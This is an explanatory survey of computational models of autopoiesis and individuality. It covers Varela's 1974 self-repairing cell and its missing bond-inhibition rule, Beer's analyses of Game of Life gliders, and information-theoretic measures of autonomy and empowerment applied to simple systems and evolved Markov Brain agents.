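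- Decay: at every step, each link has the same small probability of turning back into substrate, whether or not it has bonds.

Particles also move at random. Substrate can slip through a chain of links, but catalysts and free links can't. Bonded links never move.

A chain that closes around a catalyst acts as a membrane. Substrate enters, the catalyst turns it into links, and the new links cannot leave. When a link in the membrane decays, a free link inside is supposed to drift into the gap and bond with the broken ends. The membrane then persists although its parts keep changing. Varela and colleagues published printouts of a membrane forming and a membrane repairing itself, and concluded that the cell satisfied their definition.

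The membrane needs constant repair. Varela and colleagues report that no structure is viable unless the decay probability is below about 0.01 per step. At 0.01, a ring of twelve links, which can enclose a 3-by-3 space, loses a link about every eight steps. Without repair, it has about a six-in-a-million chance of lasting 100 steps. A larger ring breaks more often, which limits how big a cell can get.

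*Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) describes a run based on the original rules. The catalyst makes its first link at step 1, and a closed ring appears at step 16, after one link decays and the others bond again. The 1974 claim also included self-repair, which proved much harder to reproduce.

### The missing rule

Barry McMullin, an artificial life researcher at Dublin City University, published a reconstruction of the 1974 simulation in 1997. He first compared the published algorithm with the published results and found significant discrepancies (McMullin, 1997). Some of the algorithm's gaps are visible in the 1974 text. In the text, for example, links decay back into substrate, but the corresponding step of the algorithm only removes the link, so a simulation that followed that step literally would gradually run out of substrate.

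Varela gave permission to publish some old documentation and source code written in FORTRAN IV. McMullin compared the code with the printouts and found an interaction that no published description had included. The new program, SCL, is named after its three kinds of particle. It keeps the general reaction scheme but essentially sets the original algorithm aside (McMullin, 1997).

McMullin and Varela (1997) named the missing interaction *chain-based bond inhibition* and reported that the autopoietic behaviour depended on it. As von Kamp describes the rule, two links can't bond if either is next to a *chain link*, meaning a link that already has two bonds. Read literally, this would also prevent repairs, because the ends of a broken chain are usually next to chain links. Repair can work only if the restriction applies to the free link and not to the broken end it is joining.

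### Why the membrane fails without it

A catalyst can produce up to one link per step, while the twelve-link membrane loses one only about every eight steps, so production is fast enough to replace the lost links. The problem is that the new links don't stay free.

Under the published rules, two free links bond as soon as they touch, and bonded links never move. Suppose the catalyst is in the centre of the 3-by-3 space. Two links placed at random in the eight squares around it touch with probability 3/7. With three links, the probability that at least two touch is 6/7, and with four it is 69/70. The interior therefore soon fills with short, immobile chains. Each link in them lasts 100 steps on average, and the membrane will probably break many times before then. When it does, there may be no free link to fill the gap, and the catalyst can wander out, though a chain may still plug the hole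 if it happens to be in the right place.

Bond inhibition keeps the free links inside the membrane mobile. All but one of the nine squares inside the membrane touch it, so in any adjacent pair of free links, at least one touches the membrane. This prevents the pair from bonding while the membrane is intact. When a membrane link decays, its two neighbours are left with one bond each and no longer count as chain links, so they no longer inhibit bonding. A free link that drifts into the gap touches only these two, so it can bond with both and close the membrane.

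### What the discovery did to the theory

The missing rule undermined the demonstration, because readers who followed the published instructions would not get the published result. It didn't refute the definition of autopoiesis, which doesn't mention bonds or grids. The original program apparently contained the rule, so the printouts may well have been genuine. McMullin and Varela used the case to argue that researchers should publish complete software as well as summaries of their results.

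In the 1974 paper, Varela and colleagues listed the properties that the particles needed, namely specific interactions, the ability to link, mobility and decay. They suggested that this list could guide chemists looking for molecules that would form an autopoietic system. The list was incomplete, because in this model the particles also need some way to keep spare membrane parts from sticking to each other before they reach a gap. A chemist following the list would not have known to look for this property.

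It is less clear whether the rule weakens the claim that self-repair emerged from simple interactions. The rule looks designed for repair, since it keeps material available exactly where a membrane would need repair, but it is as local as the other rules. It doesn't depend on detecting a hole or on whether a link is inside or outside a cell, and it applies even beside an open chain, where there is nothing to repair. The programmers also chose every other rule, including the one that makes bonded links immobile, which creates the problem this rule addresses.

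Self-repair can therefore still count as emergent, but it is fragile, because removing one rule destroys it. That is evidence against the idea that autopoiesis arises easily wherever particles react and stick together. McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, contrasts autopoiesis with *collective autocatalysis*, in which the members of a set of chemicals help to produce one another. Collective autocatalysis appeared fairly easily in models with very different designs. McMullin concluded that none of the models reviewed was properly autopoietic, including SCL, which its designers had intended to be autopoietic.

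### Is the repaired cell autopoietic?

McMullin roughly defines autopoiesis as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation". The network must produce the boundary that confines it, and that boundary should be able to separate it from a neighbouring network of exactly the same kind, not just from a disorganised background.

The SCL cell may not satisfy the first half of the formula, because nothing in it produces the catalyst, which is present from the start and never decays. The six-point test for autopoiesis at the end of Varela and colleagues' paper exempts components that the system doesn't produce, provided they are permanent and necessary for producing others. Von Kamp points out that Maturana and Varela's longer essay of 1973 has no such exemption for whole components, and suspects that the exemption was added to accommodate the model. A real cell also takes in things it can't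 make, such as ions, but it makes its own enzymes, whereas the SCL network doesn't make the one particle that drives the production of links.

Excluding the catalyst from the cell doesn't help much, because the remaining system would be a membrane without the process that makes its links. Since SCL's grid wraps around at the edges, nothing would mark one side of the membrane as the inside, either.

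von Kamp also argues that a cell with a hole in its membrane has no boundary and has therefore stopped being autopoietic. When the hole closes, a new cell has formed and the old one has not repaired itself. The basis for this is Maturana and Varela's requirement that autopoiesis continue without interruption if a system is to keep its identity. Milan Zeleny, who built a similar model in the 1970s, took the opposite view and described the alternation of rupture and closure as the cell's natural rhythm.

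The objection about the hole seems too strict. If one missing link ends a cell's existence, then by definition a cell cannot repair its own broken membrane, although the 1974 simulation was meant to show such repair. One could instead say that the cell survives as long as its own production closes the gap before the catalyst escapes. This would require judging how large or lasting a gap can be, but it would fit the original idea that an autopoietic system compensates for disturbances. The objection about the catalyst is harder to answer, and it would apply even if the membrane never broke.

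### Instance or model

Even a cell that passed every test would exist only in a computer, but Varela and colleagues treated theirs as an actual instance of autopoiesis. They argued that the phenomenon remains the same if one replaces physical space with any space and molecules with any suitable elements. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) still described building artificial living beings or objects as a way to prove claims about life.

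Calling the simulated cell autopoietic seems to imply that it is alive, since the 1974 paper identifies the autopoietic organisation with that of living things. Maturana and Varela's 1973 essay avoids this conclusion by requiring living systems to be autopoietic in physical space, so on their view a simulated cell can be autopoietic without being alive. Dorin adopts the same criterion in *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities* (1996). Margaret Boden likewise concludes in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* that autopoiesis allows artificial life made of chemicals but not life that exists only in software.

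Other critics deny that the simulated cell is even autopoietic. A contribution to The Observer compares virtual life to a virtual forest fire, which isn't hot. It argues that however closely a program matches the formal properties of life, it has them only under someone's interpretation. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) extends this argument to autopoiesis, claiming that no purely computational process can produce its own organisation, because an observer decides that a physical process counts as a particular computation.

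The comparison with fire works better for properties that depend on matter or energy than for properties that depend only on how parts are related. A program that simulates sorting a list, for example, does sort it. The 1974 definition is about relations of production and explicitly allows different materials, which puts autopoiesis closer to sorting than to fire. A critic can reply that a computer doesn't really produce links, because it only changes the numbers stored in its memory, and the memory remains when the simulated membrane disappears. But atoms also remain when a bacterium dies. The disagreement is about whether changing the state of something that already exists can count as producing a component, which the 1974 definition doesn't settle.

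The simulation could still refute a claim about its rules even if its membrane is only a model of one, because whether that membrane repairs itself depends on the published algorithm.

### Later models

von Kamp built an extended version of SCL, called SCL-DIV, to remove both objections to the original cell. Catalysts now help to make more catalysts, so the cell produces them too. Links no longer decay at random. They survive as long as they have enough "lifetime units", which particles can pass to one another, so the membrane can stay closed while links enter it and parts of it split off. The cells also grow and divide. By von Kamp's criteria they are autopoietic, but they achieve this by avoiding holes, so they don't vindicate the 1974 account of how a broken membrane heals.

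von Kamp also assessed other researchers' models:

| Model | How it works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Peng, 1998 | Ready-made fat-like molecules assemble into small clusters called micelles | Not autopoietic, because the micelles don't make the molecules |
| Mayer and Rasmussen, 1998 | Micelles help to make more of their own molecules and then divide | Autopoietic, although the molecules never decay |
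| Ono and Ikegami, 1999 | Catalysts make both membrane particles and more catalysts | Autopoietic |

In Ono and Ikegami's model, membrane particles have no explicit bonds, and attraction and repulsion between neighbours keep them together. The missing rule, bond inhibition, therefore seems to solve a problem with SCL's rigid chains rather than meet a general requirement for autopoiesis.

Later models used more realistic chemistry and movement. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli (2008) modelled a minimal cell with a membrane made of lipids, the fatty molecules in real membranes, and short protein chains that form channels through it. Wang, Doursat and Bourgine (2014), in *A Hybrid Off/On-Lattice Model of Emergence and Maintenance Autopoiesis*, let free molecules move continuously and arranged only the membrane in a regular pattern. In *Emergence of autopoietic vesicles able to grow, repair and reproduce*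 (2023), closed membranes arise in a simple particle system. When one breaks, its fragments can repair themselves into complete vesicles, so the same process provides both repair and reproduction.

These models are hard to compare. McMullin's 2004 review, *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, listed the relationship between detailed models, coarser models and laboratory chemistry as an open problem. Whether a model succeeds also depends on how autopoiesis is defined. Under the definition in the 2023 vesicle paper, a structure is autopoietic if it can produce its components and repair itself from within. This is easier to check than the 1974 definition, but it leaves out the requirement that the components form a distinct unit.

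In 2024 Kliska and Nehaniv presented a three-dimensional model inspired by dendrites (branching structures) and asked whether a self-producing system needs a spatial boundary. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* requires only that a machine continuously regenerate its own structure while responding to its environment. Without a membrane, the theorist needs another way to say which parts belong to the system, a problem that also arises when *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* treats a glider as autopoietic.

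## Finding individuals in cellular automata

A glider in Conway's Game of Life looks like one thing moving across the grid, but the grid's cells only switch on and off in place. The glider's five live cells fit in a 3-by-3 square, and after twelve steps they occupy a new square that shares no cell with the first. Its shape also changes along the way. Anyone who calls the glider an individual therefore has to explain what stays the same.

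The grid can't be permanently split into a glider and its environment. Biehl points out in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* that a grid can contain one glider and, further along its path, a second glider exactly where the first will be seventeen steps later. The grid then contains two stages of what looks like the same glider, so no function of the grid alone can return "the" state of that glider.

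### Beer's glider and its environments

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, treats the glider as a toy example of autopoiesis, or self-production. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer includes dead cells in the glider, because its live cells can produce the next stage only if the cells touching them are dead. Counted this way, a glider has 5 live cells and 17 dead ones, and the dead cells form its boundary. Beer checked all 512 possible 3-by-3 patterns and found 16 that behave as gliders in empty space. They have two shapes, the wedge and the rocket, each with four orientations and two mirror images. An undisturbed glider alternates between wedge and rocket.

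A ring of 24 cells surrounds the glider. Beer tried every combination of live and dead cells in this ring, 16,777,216 in all, with everything further out dead, and checked what happened at the next step.

| Result after one step | Wedge | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Same glider state as in empty space | 8,320 | 15,456 |
| A different glider state | 64,120 | 7,040 |
| No glider | 16,704,776 | 16,754,720 |

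More than 99.5% of environments destroy either shape. Among those that a wedge survives, 43,008, or 59%, make it reverse direction.

The rules of Life determine how each environment affects the glider. In one kind of reversal, for example, a certain dead cell that touches three live cells of the glider must stay dead. A fourth live neighbour prevents a birth, so the cell's only neighbour in the ring must be alive. Beer worked out such conditions for each of six classes of survivable environment. Every change of course needs live cells in at least two separate places around the glider, so two gliders in an otherwise empty grid can't redirect each other. They either pass without effect or at least one disintegrates.

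Beer also let the ring and the glider evolve together by the ordinary rules. A wedge survives 72,440 environments for one step, but only 4,458 of those for two steps, 2,362 for five and 2,241 for more than ten. The last figure is about one in 7,500 of all the environments tried.

Beer concludes that a glider's own organisation divides environments into good and bad ones, and divides the survivable ones into classes that matter to the glider. Ezequiel Di Paolo had argued that autopoiesis alone distinguishes only survival from death, with nothing better or worse in between. Beer replies that a glider's present state affects what it can survive next. A glider in its wedge form survives about three times as many environments as one in its rocket form. But an undisturbed glider alternates between the two forms regardless of danger, so this difference is weak evidence that anything is better or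 worse for the glider.

### When is it the same glider?

If a glider reverses direction in a single step, one could say that it turned round or that it died and another glider appeared. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), Beer counts a glider as the same as an earlier one if it lies entirely within the cells that the earlier one could have influenced. By this rule, the glider turned round. Hobbyists can redirect gliders over several steps, but in every case Beer examined there was a moment without a glider, so Beer counts the resulting glider as a new one.

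The same paper applies the rule to random grids. If each cell starts alive with probability p, the expected number of gliders per cell is 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷. This is highest at p = 5/22, where a 100-by-100 grid starts with about 1.2 gliders on average. Almost all of these disappear at the next step, and nearly all the gliders present then are new. For starting densities between 0.2 and 0.6, the number of gliders peaks after about 60 steps and then slowly declines.

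*Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) also worked out how the environment responds to the glider, and derived every possible glider life in sufficiently small grids. A 2020 paper showed how to derive the glider's responses from its organisation, without trying each environment. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) presents this organisation in full, as a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links. Each process turns a 3-by-3 neighbourhood into the next state of its central cell, and the links show which results contribute to which later processes. Of the processes, 32 produce cells that the glider sheds, and the rest belong to a closed loop, which is Beer's answer to what stays the same in the glider.

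The 2024 paper also allows live cells in the next ring out, which has 32 cells and affects the cells that the glider moves into. With both rings counted, about 0.13% of the configurations with a glider in the middle still have a glider one step later. The 2014 counts give an average of 0.28% for the two shapes.

Beer and colleagues acknowledge that the results partly depend on the observer, because they treat any disruption of the organisation as death. A block that loses one cell is complete again a step later. Under their rule, one block has died and another has formed, whereas Krakovna and Kumar's definition of robustness allows the same block to recover. The disagreement over whether a simulated cell survives a hole in its membrane is also about whether to count a temporary disruption as death.

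The method also starts with patterns that people have already recognised. Biehl notes that Beer gives no general formal definition of which structures are individuals. Finding individuals in an unfamiliar cellular automaton would require one.

### Patterns whose parts make each other more probable

Biehl, with Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani, proposed such a definition. A pattern here is an assignment of values to some cells at some times, so it can move and change shape. Suppose someone divides a pattern x into parts x₁, x₂ and so on. Its *specific local integration* for that division is

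log ( p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …) )

For a given division of a pattern into parts, this measure is positive if the whole pattern is more probable than it would be if the parts were independent. *Complete local integration* is the lowest value over all possible divisions, and the pattern is an individual if that value is positive. The intuition is that half an organism is much rarer than a whole one, so finding one half makes the other more likely.

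Biehl calculated the individuals only in very simple systems with two variables. One system has two bits that never change or affect each other, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The pattern "the first bit is 1 now and 1 at the next step" has a probability of 1/2, while the probabilities of its two parts multiply to 1/4. Its integration is 1 bit, so the persisting bit is an individual. The definition correctly gives a pattern that includes both bits an integration of zero, because the bits are independent and separating them loses nothing.

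The definition also counts some less desirable patterns as individuals. Suppose a bit stays at 1 for three steps. The pattern "1 at the first step and 1 at the third" scores 1 bit, even though it skips the second step. The first two steps, the last two, and all three together also score 1 bit, so one unchanging bit counts as four overlapping individuals. Biehl accepts that soap bubbles qualify too, and treats being an individual as only one requirement for being an agent.

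Another problem is that a slight correlation can make two things count as one individual, depending on their current values. If the two constant bits start out equal with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, the pattern in which both are always 1 has an integration of 0.029 bits, so the pair is now an individual. If one bit is 1 and the other 0, the integration is −0.029 bits and the pair is not an individual. A minimum score above zero would exclude such cases, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

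Biehl's and Beer's definitions classify most gliders in a random starting grid differently. Beer counts a glider that forms there by chance as a glider, even if it is about to disintegrate. Biehl's measure of integration is exactly zero for any pattern confined to the first moment, because the starting cells are independent. A chance glider can therefore be part of an individual only if the pattern includes later steps. This seems reasonable, because five live cells that happen to fall in the right places haven't yet done anything to maintain the pattern.

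### Individuals that carry information forward

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in a journal in 2020, look for groups of variables that predict their own future. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment and S′ the next state of the system. They define three quantities:

- Autonomy, A* = I(S′; S), is how much the system's present state reveals about its next one.
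- Non-closure, nC = I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.
- A second kind of autonomy, A = I(S′; S | E), is how much the system adds for someone who already knows the environment.

One can find an individual by starting with a few variables and adding more. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the added variables probably belong to the individual.

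Krakauer and colleagues prove that autonomy never falls when the system grows. In Biehl's example of two unrelated bits, each bit has an autonomy of 1 bit and the pair has 2 bits. Expanding the system for as long as autonomy rises would therefore combine them, while Biehl's measure treats them as separate. Non-closure can prevent this mistake because it is already zero for a single bit, so adding the other can't lower it. But a single unchanging bit then has full autonomy and perfect closure, so it counts as an individual as much as any single bit can. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that living individuals also need mechanisms that correct errors, but the three formulas don't include such mechanisms.

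They also propose A* − A as a measure of individuality for communities and colonies, and expect it to be high when a system and its environment depend on each other in complex ways. However, it is negative in their own standard example of such dependence. Suppose S and E are independent fair bits, and S′ is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither S nor E alone gives any information about S′, but together they determine it, so A* = 0, A = 1 and the difference is −1. The difference is +1 if the system and its environment share the same fair bit, which never changes. The measure is therefore high when the system already contains the information its environment could provide.

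Gliders are a problem for this approach because they move from cell to cell, while S is a fixed set of variables. S can be a patch of cells that a glider crosses, but not the glider itself, and the patch's next state depends on whether a glider is arriving from outside. Biehl takes this as a reason to reject fixed sets of variables as a general definition of individuals. An individual has to be able to move from some cells to others, and to exist in some histories of a system but not others.

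### Telling copies apart

Two gliders at different places on a grid can be exact copies, so their contents can't show which later glider came from which earlier one. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, November 2026) distinguishes copies by what happens when someone changes them. It defines an individual's history as a series of connected regions that meets two main conditions. First, the contents must change by at most k bits per step, measured by the length of the shortest program that turns one step's contents into the next's. Second, for at least three quarters of the possible replacements of a region's contents, someone looking at a later region could work out the replacement with at most k extra bits.

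Doubrovinski proves that watching a single history isn't enough to find individuals. Suppose each cell holds two bits. The first bits contain the same pattern in two places, and the second bits are all zero. Under one rule nothing changes, and under another the second bits move one cell to the right at each step. Both rules produce the same history, because the moving bits are all zero. But if an experimenter changes the second bits inside the left-hand copy of the pattern, the change reaches the right-hand copy only under the second rule. This doesn't refute Biehl or Krakauer and colleagues, because their probabilities cover many possible histories.

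The main example is a cellular automaton in which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1. At any step n that is a power of two, the grid contains the sum of four copies of the starting pattern, shifted n cells up, down, left and right. Doubrovinski proves that a square of side q splits into four separate individuals by step q.

A glider does much worse than the parity automaton under Doubrovinski's condition. The condition concerns changes to the glider's own contents, whereas Beer changes the cells around it. If an experimenter fills the glider's 22 cells at random, the result is rarely a glider, and a few hundred steps later the place where the glider would have been is usually empty. An observer looking there could learn almost nothing about what the experimenter put in, so the glider fails unless k is about 22 bits, enough to specify the entire replacement.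 The parity automaton passes because it preserves whatever anyone puts into it, organised or not. Glider-sized patterns aren't an ideal test, however, because Doubrovinski's results hold only up to unspecified constants, which could exceed 22 bits.

### A chemistry of gliders

*Towards chemistries in dynamical systems* (Biehl and Virgo, July 2026) describes patterns as molecules and their changes as reactions. An observer chooses which patterns to look for, where to look, and which reactions are possible. For gliders, the reactions are creation, destruction, and movement to any state that Beer's rule allows. The observer then explains each step of the grid with as few reactions as possible. If there is always exactly one shortest explanation, the chemistry is *unambiguous*.

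The glider chemistry passes this test. Two gliders never fit within the area that one earlier glider could influence, and a later glider never has two possible origins among the earlier gliders. Biehl and Virgo say this is easy to see by trying it. An observer can therefore tell which glider is which even through collisions, whereas methods that pick out patterns separately at each step leave this unclear.

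Single live cells fail if they can move to neighbouring cells, because their movement is ambiguous: a new live cell has three live neighbours at the previous step, and any of them could be the one that moved. The chemistry is unambiguous if live cells can only stay where they are. This fits how people talk about Life, since they rarely describe single cells as moving. Biehl and Virgo speculate that people see a glider as a moving object because its movement is unambiguous.

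The test can't identify individuals by itself, though. If the only reactions are creation and destruction, every step has exactly one explanation, so any pattern has an unambiguous chemistry. The interesting patterns are those for which an observer can add movement or reproduction without creating ambiguity. Biehl and Virgo also leave open a problem with symmetric patterns. The observer looks for a glider at each position in eight orientations, including mirror images, and only one of them can match. A block looks the same in all eight, so the observer counts it eight times.

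### The cost of checking everything

Most of the definite results about gliders come from checking every possible environment, which soon becomes impossible as more surrounding cells are included. At a billion environments per second, a computer could check every combination of states of the 24 cells around a glider in about a sixtieth of a second. With the next ring included, there are 56 cells, and the check would take more than two years. With a third ring, there are 96 cells, and it would take about 2.5 trillion years. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* therefore covers only a sample of the environments with two rings.

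Looking backwards in time is no easier. More than 40 billion 7-by-7 configurations produce a glider in one step, and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ 9-by-9 configurations are candidates for producing one in two steps. For later steps, Beer used random samples. These are good enough for estimating average numbers of gliders, but they can easily miss rare environments in which a glider survives.

Complete local integration takes even more computation. There are about 4.5 quadrillion ways to divide the 22 cells of a single glider snapshot, and an individual has to extend over several snapshots.

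Solving for the conditions often takes less computation than listing the cases. In one of Beer's classes, 11 of the 24 surrounding cells can have any value, 7 have fixed values and the other 6 have four permitted combinations. We can therefore calculate that the class contains 2¹¹ × 4 = 8,192 environments without checking each one.

Gaul, in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata* (2024), prefers this approach for automata with larger neighbourhoods. In Life, 20 cells surround a block and its boundary, so there are about a million environments to check. In one of Gaul's examples, each cell responds to others up to five cells away, the block is 6 by 6, and 420 cells surround it and its boundary, so there are about 10¹²⁶ environments. Gaul replaces lists of individual cells with limits on the density of live cells around each point. Someone still has to decide how many steps a damaged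 block may take to recover before it counts as dead, a choice Gaul describes as partly arbitrary.

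## Several measures of autonomy applied to the same simple systems

*Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective* (Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, 2008) proposed two formulas, A* and A, as measures of how far a system determines its own states. It proposed both because each gives wrong answers for some systems. Krakauer and colleagues later used the same formulas to find individuals.

Suppose a clock alternates between 0 and 1, and a lamp is on whenever the clock reads 1. The clock determines its own next state and the lamp doesn't, so the clock should score 1 bit and the lamp 0. But the lamp's present state predicts its next state as well as the clock's predicts its own, so A* = I(S′; S) is 1 bit for both, which is too high for the lamp. Each one's present state also perfectly predicts the other's next state. Once the environment's state is known, the system's own state therefore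 adds no information, and A = I(S′; S | E) is 0 for both, which is too low for the clock.

Bertschinger and colleagues therefore recommend A, conditioned on the environment's history, for systems that can't influence their environment, and A* for systems that fully control it. When each influences the other, recorded states can't show which one is responsible for the system's next state. An experimenter who knows how the two are connected can use a causal version of the measure instead. If the experimenter sets the clock and the lamp independently at random, the clock's next reading still depends on its last one, while the lamp's next state depends only on the clock. But the causal version can't separate the two influences when system and environment determine the next state only in combination, as in the earlier example of two independent bits.

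Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, built a similar measure, *G-autonomy*, from a standard statistical method. One predicts a variable from the past of its environment, then again with the variable's own past included. G-autonomy is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first error variance to the second. If the variance halves, G-autonomy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For Gaussian variables it is exactly twice the conditional mutual information in nats, so it is close to A and gives the same wrong result for the clock. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, point out that if an autonomous element has an exact duplicate, neither element appears autonomous, because each can be predicted equally well from the other's past, though the pair is still autonomous when treated as one system.

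### Empowerment

A measure from 2005 concerns what an agent could do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define *empowerment* as the most information that an agent's actions could convey to its own later sensor reading:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(actions; later sensor reading)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

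On a bounded grid, an agent can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In the middle, the five actions lead to five different squares, so empowerment one step ahead is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent in place, so the five actions lead to only three different squares and empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Empowerment is the maximum over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among the actions. An agent that chose all five equally often would stay in the corner 60% of the time and convey only 1.37 bits.

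The agent is the same in both squares, so the walls account for the whole difference. An agent that could only move left, move right or stay put would also score 1.58 bits in the middle of the grid, so the score alone doesn't distinguish a limited body from a bad position. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) also defines an average over all states of the world, weighted by their probability. This average still depends on the room. If every square is equally likely, the four-move agent averages 1.85 bits in a 3-by-3 room and 2.05 bits in a 5-by-5 room.

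Empowerment also depends on what the agent's sensors report. On an unbounded grid, five steps can take the agent to any of 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. Close to the box, empowerment rose as high as 7.79 bits because the agent could also choose where the box ended up, but it stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere when the sensor didn't report the box.

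Klyubin and colleagues wanted empowerment to give an agent a general-purpose way to rank situations, not to test for agency. Their companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, describes it as a property of the loop that connects an agent's actions to its perceptions. It is a poor test of agency because it ignores the agent's policy, so an agent that always goes left has the same empowerment as one that looks for cheese.

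*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. An agent in a corner that doesn't know about the walls has a subjective empowerment of 2.32 bits and an objective empowerment of 1.58 bits. The paper also distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle from the control it retains once it chooses actions to suit an objective. The agent that always goes left retains none. MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts a policy, would give the same agent the highest possible score for the goal of being one square to the left.

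### Ninety-seven evolved agents

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) calculated a wide range of measures for the same set of agents. Each agent was a *Markov Brain*, a small network of on-off units whose connections and logic evolve by mutation and selection. It had four or five sensors, three motor units and at most four hidden units in between. The hidden and motor units followed deterministic rules.

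The agents had to follow a path across a grid, with symbols on the path marking left and right turns. They earned a point for every path location they visited and lost a quarter of a point for every step off the path. Albantakis used three versions of the task:

- Fixed symbols: 0 always meant left and 1 always meant right, so an agent could simply react.
- Two changing symbols: the meanings were random in each trial, so an agent had to work them out and remember them.
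- Four changing symbols: the same, but with symbols drawn from four possibilities.

Evolution ran 50 times on each version, for 50,000 generations with fixed symbols and 150,000 with changing ones. Albantakis kept one agent from each run and analysed those that completed every path, which left 50, 31 and 16 agents from the three versions respectively. All 97 also completed two paths that were not used in their evolution.

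In some successful agents, signals passed between hidden units in one direction only, though individual units could feed back on themselves, while in others two or more hidden units formed a loop. Albantakis measured this difference by the size of the largest group of units in which every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries. Both designs evolved in all three versions, although most agents with fixed symbols had no loops between units.

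The agents all completed the paths, but not all in the same way. Two of the agents with four changing symbols had no working connection to either symbol sensor, so they must have found the turns some other way. If a measure differs between two successful agents, the difference may therefore reflect their behaviour as well as their wiring.

### What the measures calculate

In the main measures, S is the network's state and S′ is its next state. Albantakis used the sensors in place of the wider environment.

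| Measure | What it calculates | What it mostly reflected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-motor information | I(sensors; motors one step later) | The task |
| A* | I(S′; S) | The task and the wiring |
| A | Uncertainty about the hidden and motor units for someone who knows the last four sensor readings | The task |
| Information flow | I(S′; sensors \| S) (non-closure, with the sensors as the environment) | Little difference between tasks |
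| Multi-information | Sum of the units' entropies minus the entropy of the whole network | The wiring, and partly the task |
| Effective information | I(S′; S) when the experimenter starts the network in every state equally often | The task and the wiring |
| Causal A | A, recalculated from such experiments | The task and the wiring |
| Integrated information, Φ | How much the parts' influence on each other depends on the network's weakest link | The wiring |
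| Internal share of causes | Fraction of the direct causes of motor states that lies in the hidden units | Individual agents |

(In general A is the conditional mutual information given earlier. It reduces to the leftover uncertainty in the table because these networks contain no randomness.)

Effective information can differ from A* because a system may never visit some of its possible states. For example, if a smoke alarm stays on once triggered but has never been triggered, its recorded state is always "off", so A* is zero. If an experimenter sets the alarm to on and off equally often in clean air, it stays in the state it was set to, so the effective information is 1 bit.

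Φ comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. If all four starting combinations are equally likely, two bits that swap values at every step have the same A* and effective information as Biehl's two unchanging bits. But Φ is positive for the swapping pair and zero for Biehl's pair, because nothing connects Biehl's bits. Albantakis points out that measures of informational closure in general may not distinguish one unified system from several independent ones.

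### Where they agreed and disagreed

The measure A was close to zero for the agents with fixed symbols and about 1 bit for the others, with little variation within each version of the task. The bit is probably the agent's memory of which symbol meant left. Agents that stored it had similar scores regardless of how their networks were built.

Causal A, by contrast, varied substantially between agents on the same version. It had a correlation of 0.70 with A and 0.93 with effective information. A* and A had a correlation of 0.85, but A hardly varied within a version, so most of that correlation must come from the difference between agents that needed memory and agents that didn't. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether the two measures would rank two agents on the same task in the same order.

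Several measures could separate agents that did the same task with different wiring. In every version, the agents with the highest A* had loops between units. The total integrated information across all the mechanisms in an agent's network correlated at 0.80 with the size of the largest connected group. Φ also separated the designs, but this follows from its definition, since Φ is zero in any network without loops between units. Sensor-motor information depends only on inputs and outputs, so it cannot separate agents whose behaviour is identical.

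The internal share of causes varied widely within every version and didn't correlate with any other proposed measure of autonomy. Information flow didn't clearly correlate with Φ, although both are supposed to show whether a system is closed off from its environment.

One measure, the complexity of the networks' activity, reversed its ranking of the tasks when it was applied to different data. Albantakis estimated this complexity from how well the activity could be compressed. In recordings of agents doing the task, activity was least complex in those with two changing symbols. When Albantakis instead started the networks in every possible state and held their sensors constant, those agents had the most complex activity. Albantakis's explanation is that the environment produces nearly all the complexity in agents with fixed symbols, while agents with memory are capable of more complex activity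 than they show during the task.

Albantakis mentions empowerment but does not calculate it. Empowerment would probably not have distinguished the designs, because agents with the same working sensors and motors have the same options when they are in the same place.

### Wrong measures or several properties?

Some of the disagreement is plainly error. The clock controls the lamp, so a measure that gives the clock no autonomy is wrong. In *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) object to correlation-based measures because they can't separate the system's contribution from the environment's. Albantakis likewise sees little reason to prefer such measures when the experimenter knows the whole network and can intervene on it.

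Memory poses another problem for A. The bit that A measured had come from the environment, and Albantakis expects that this bit might vanish if the calculation included more past sensor readings. With a long enough history, A might measure only noise from inside the system. It would then not count an agent's learning from experience as autonomy, which seems wrong, because memory lets an agent do more than react to its current surroundings. Bertschinger's 2009 report for the Max Planck Society had already found a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory.

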